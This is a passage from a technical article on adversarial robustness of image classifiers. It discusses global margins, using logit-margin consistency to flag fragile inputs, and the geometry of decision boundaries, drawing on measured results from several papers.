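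That seems to make the global margin the right one to report for this attacker, but a single misclassified image sets it to zero, and practically every image network misclassifies at least one in a test set of thousands.

One wrong label in the test set can make the smallest margin zero, even for a classifier that never errs. An ambiguous image makes it nearly zero, because some decision boundary has to pass close to the image. In a test set of 10,000 images, either one changes robust accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points.

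The minimum also depends on how many inputs we include. Half the smallest ℓ∞ distance between classes is an upper limit on the global margin. Risse and colleagues measured this distance on 10,000 images, after removing duplicates and corrupted images, and found 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.88 for MNIST. Yang and colleagues used the full training sets and found 0.212 and 0.737.

A report should include the smallest margins rather than discard them as noise, because this attacker is looking for them. People should check the labels on those inputs and keep the cases where the label is right. No ordinary test set is large enough to rule out rare weaknesses. If all 10,000 test inputs withstand attacks at radius r, the true share of vulnerable inputs could still be as high as about 0.03%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker with 10,000 files of their own would have about a 95% chance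 of finding at least one that is vulnerable.

### Flagging fragile decisions from the scores

A system in use often needs to know whether its decision about one particular input is fragile. Attacking every incoming image to find out takes too long, but the logit margin is available as soon as the network has classified the image. Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if both margins put all inputs in the same order:

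$$d_{\text{in}}(x_1) \le d_{\text{in}}(x_2) \iff d_{\text{out}}(x_1) \le d_{\text{out}}(x_2).$$

Here d_out is the lead of the predicted class, and d_in is the distance to the nearest change of prediction. Both are defined whether or not the prediction is correct, because the correct label isn't available when a system is in use.

They prove that every radius has a logit-margin threshold separating the fragile inputs from the stable ones if and only if the two orders agree. If two inputs swap places, then at a radius between their distances, the fragile one has the larger logit margin, so no threshold gets both right. A small Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee that the orders agree. With a constant of 1, inputs at distances 1 and 2 from the boundary could have logit margins of 0.9 and 0.5.

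No real network is perfectly consistent, so they measured how consistent each one is, using the FAB attack to estimate the distances. The Kendall correlation is the share of image pairs that the two margins rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. AUROC is the chance that a random fragile image has a smaller logit margin than a random stable one. The last column gives the share of stable images that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold catches 95% of the fragile ones.

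| Robust networks | Number | Kendall correlation | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 17 | 0.68–0.82 | 93–98% | 13–33% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 13 | 0.74–0.85 | 94–98% | 12–30% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 10 | 0.66–0.80 | 96–99% | 6–22% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 5 | 0.63–0.78 | 91–96% | 25–36% |
| Exception: Ding and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 1 | 0.28 | 67% | 83% |
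| Exception: Xu and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 1 | 0.43 | 83% | 83% |

For most networks this is a useful filter. Out of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 500 of them fragile, a typical detector would catch 475 of the fragile ones and wrongly flag between 65 and 165 of the stable ones. For either of the two exceptions, it would wrongly flag over 400 stable images, which is hardly better than flagging everything.

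Both exceptions come from methods that train for large input-space margins, so a defender who adopts such a method may lose the low-compute detector. Nobody has established why these methods are exceptions. For the network of Ding and colleagues, part of the mismatch may come from inaccurate distance measurements, because untargeted attacks were much weaker than targeted ones on that network and Ngnawé and colleagues used untargeted FAB. The ℓ2 network of Ding and colleagues, which was almost exactly as robust under AutoAttack as they had reported, has a fairly high correlation of 0.66.

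The two exceptions still contain some of the information. Ngnawé and colleagues used 5,000 training images to train a small extra network that takes the features in the last hidden layer and predicts the measured distance. This raised the correlations to 0.57 and 0.62 and cut the false alarms to 51% and 33%.

Margin consistency also reduces the number of images a tester must attack. After attacking 500 random images to find a threshold, a tester can estimate robust accuracy on the whole test set by counting the correctly classified images with logit margins above that threshold. On most of the networks, the average error stayed below two percentage points even with 300 attacked images. The estimates were again poor for the two exceptions.

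The detector finds fragile inputs rather than attacks specifically. The perturbed images in these experiments lay just past the boundary and had tiny logit margins, so the threshold would flag them too. An attacker who knows about the threshold can keep perturbing an image until the wrong class leads by more than the threshold. That takes a larger perturbation, and Ngnawé and colleagues didn't test how much larger.

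Two papers from 2026 are relevant to the idea, but neither is a direct replication. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* reports that, across 84 trained convolutional networks and transformers, the images whose labels flipped under perturbation mostly had small logit margins. Adding how much the perturbation shifted the scores and a related consistency score to the logit margin improved the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect predictions by only 0.003. The logit margin therefore already contained nearly all the useful information, at least for finding mistakes on unperturbed images.

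In *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to microscope slides of lung tumours. They reported Kendall correlations of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation between the logit margin and the distance to the boundary in the network's last layer of features. That distance is calculated from the same score differences as the logit margin, divided by the distances between the classes' weight vectors, so a high correlation is close to automatic and is little evidence of how far anyone would have to alter a slide to change its classification.

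### Beyond the nearest point

Two inputs can have the same margin even if the decision boundary is close to one in only one direction and close to the other in many.

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images and searched for the shortest perturbation that changes each image's label. They then repeatedly searched for the shortest one at right angles to all the earlier ones, up to 50 per image. All lengths are in ℓ2. The table shows how many images had first, second and tenth perturbations no longer than the stated length, and these counts are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

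| Network | Length | First direction | Second | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.1 | 46 | 34 | 12 |
| Ordinary training | 0.25 | 98 | 95 | 89 |
| Adversarial training | 1 | 60 | 40 | 19 |
| Adversarial training | 2 | 97 | 94 | 81 |

In the ordinary network, a perturbation of length 0.25 succeeds in the tenth direction almost as often as in the first. The pattern is much the same in the adversarially trained network for perturbations eight to ten times as long. Adversarial training therefore moves the boundary away from the image in many directions, but the boundary still surrounds the image on many sides. A training step that moved the boundary back only at its nearest point would increase the margin little, because other points lie almost as close.

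These counts are also evidence about the boundary's shape. For a linear classifier with ten classes, an exact search would run out after nine directions, because each step removes the only direction that leads towards one of the nine rival classes. The search found 50 directions for every image. Limits on pixel values and inexact searching could add a few, but probably not 41 at such short distances, so the boundary must bend around the image. Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature directly and found that adversarial training makes the boundary flatter.

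All these lengths are upper bounds, and 50 directions is a small part of the 3,072 possible. The researchers also measured distances along random mixtures of the 50 directions, but left out any mixture where the boundary lay beyond the legal pixel range. For the ordinary network, that sometimes removed more than half of the mixtures, so the remaining distances look shorter than they should. On MNIST, where most pixels are at one end of the range, the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the images.

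An attacker who knows the network and can change every pixel needs only the direction in which the decision boundary is closest, so the margin is still the right measure for that attacker. Other directions matter when the attack is restricted. An attacker who can only add keywords to a file, or who has to guess at the network's gradients, may be unable to use the best direction, but is more likely to find another that works if the boundary is nearly as close in many directions.

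Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, estimate how much decision boundary there is near the data by sampling random points and counting how many lie within a small distance of the boundary. In convolutional networks, less boundary near the data was associated with higher ordinary accuracy, while in fully connected networks the relationship varied by task. They did not test whether the amount of boundary near the data predicts the success of restricted attacks better than the margin does.
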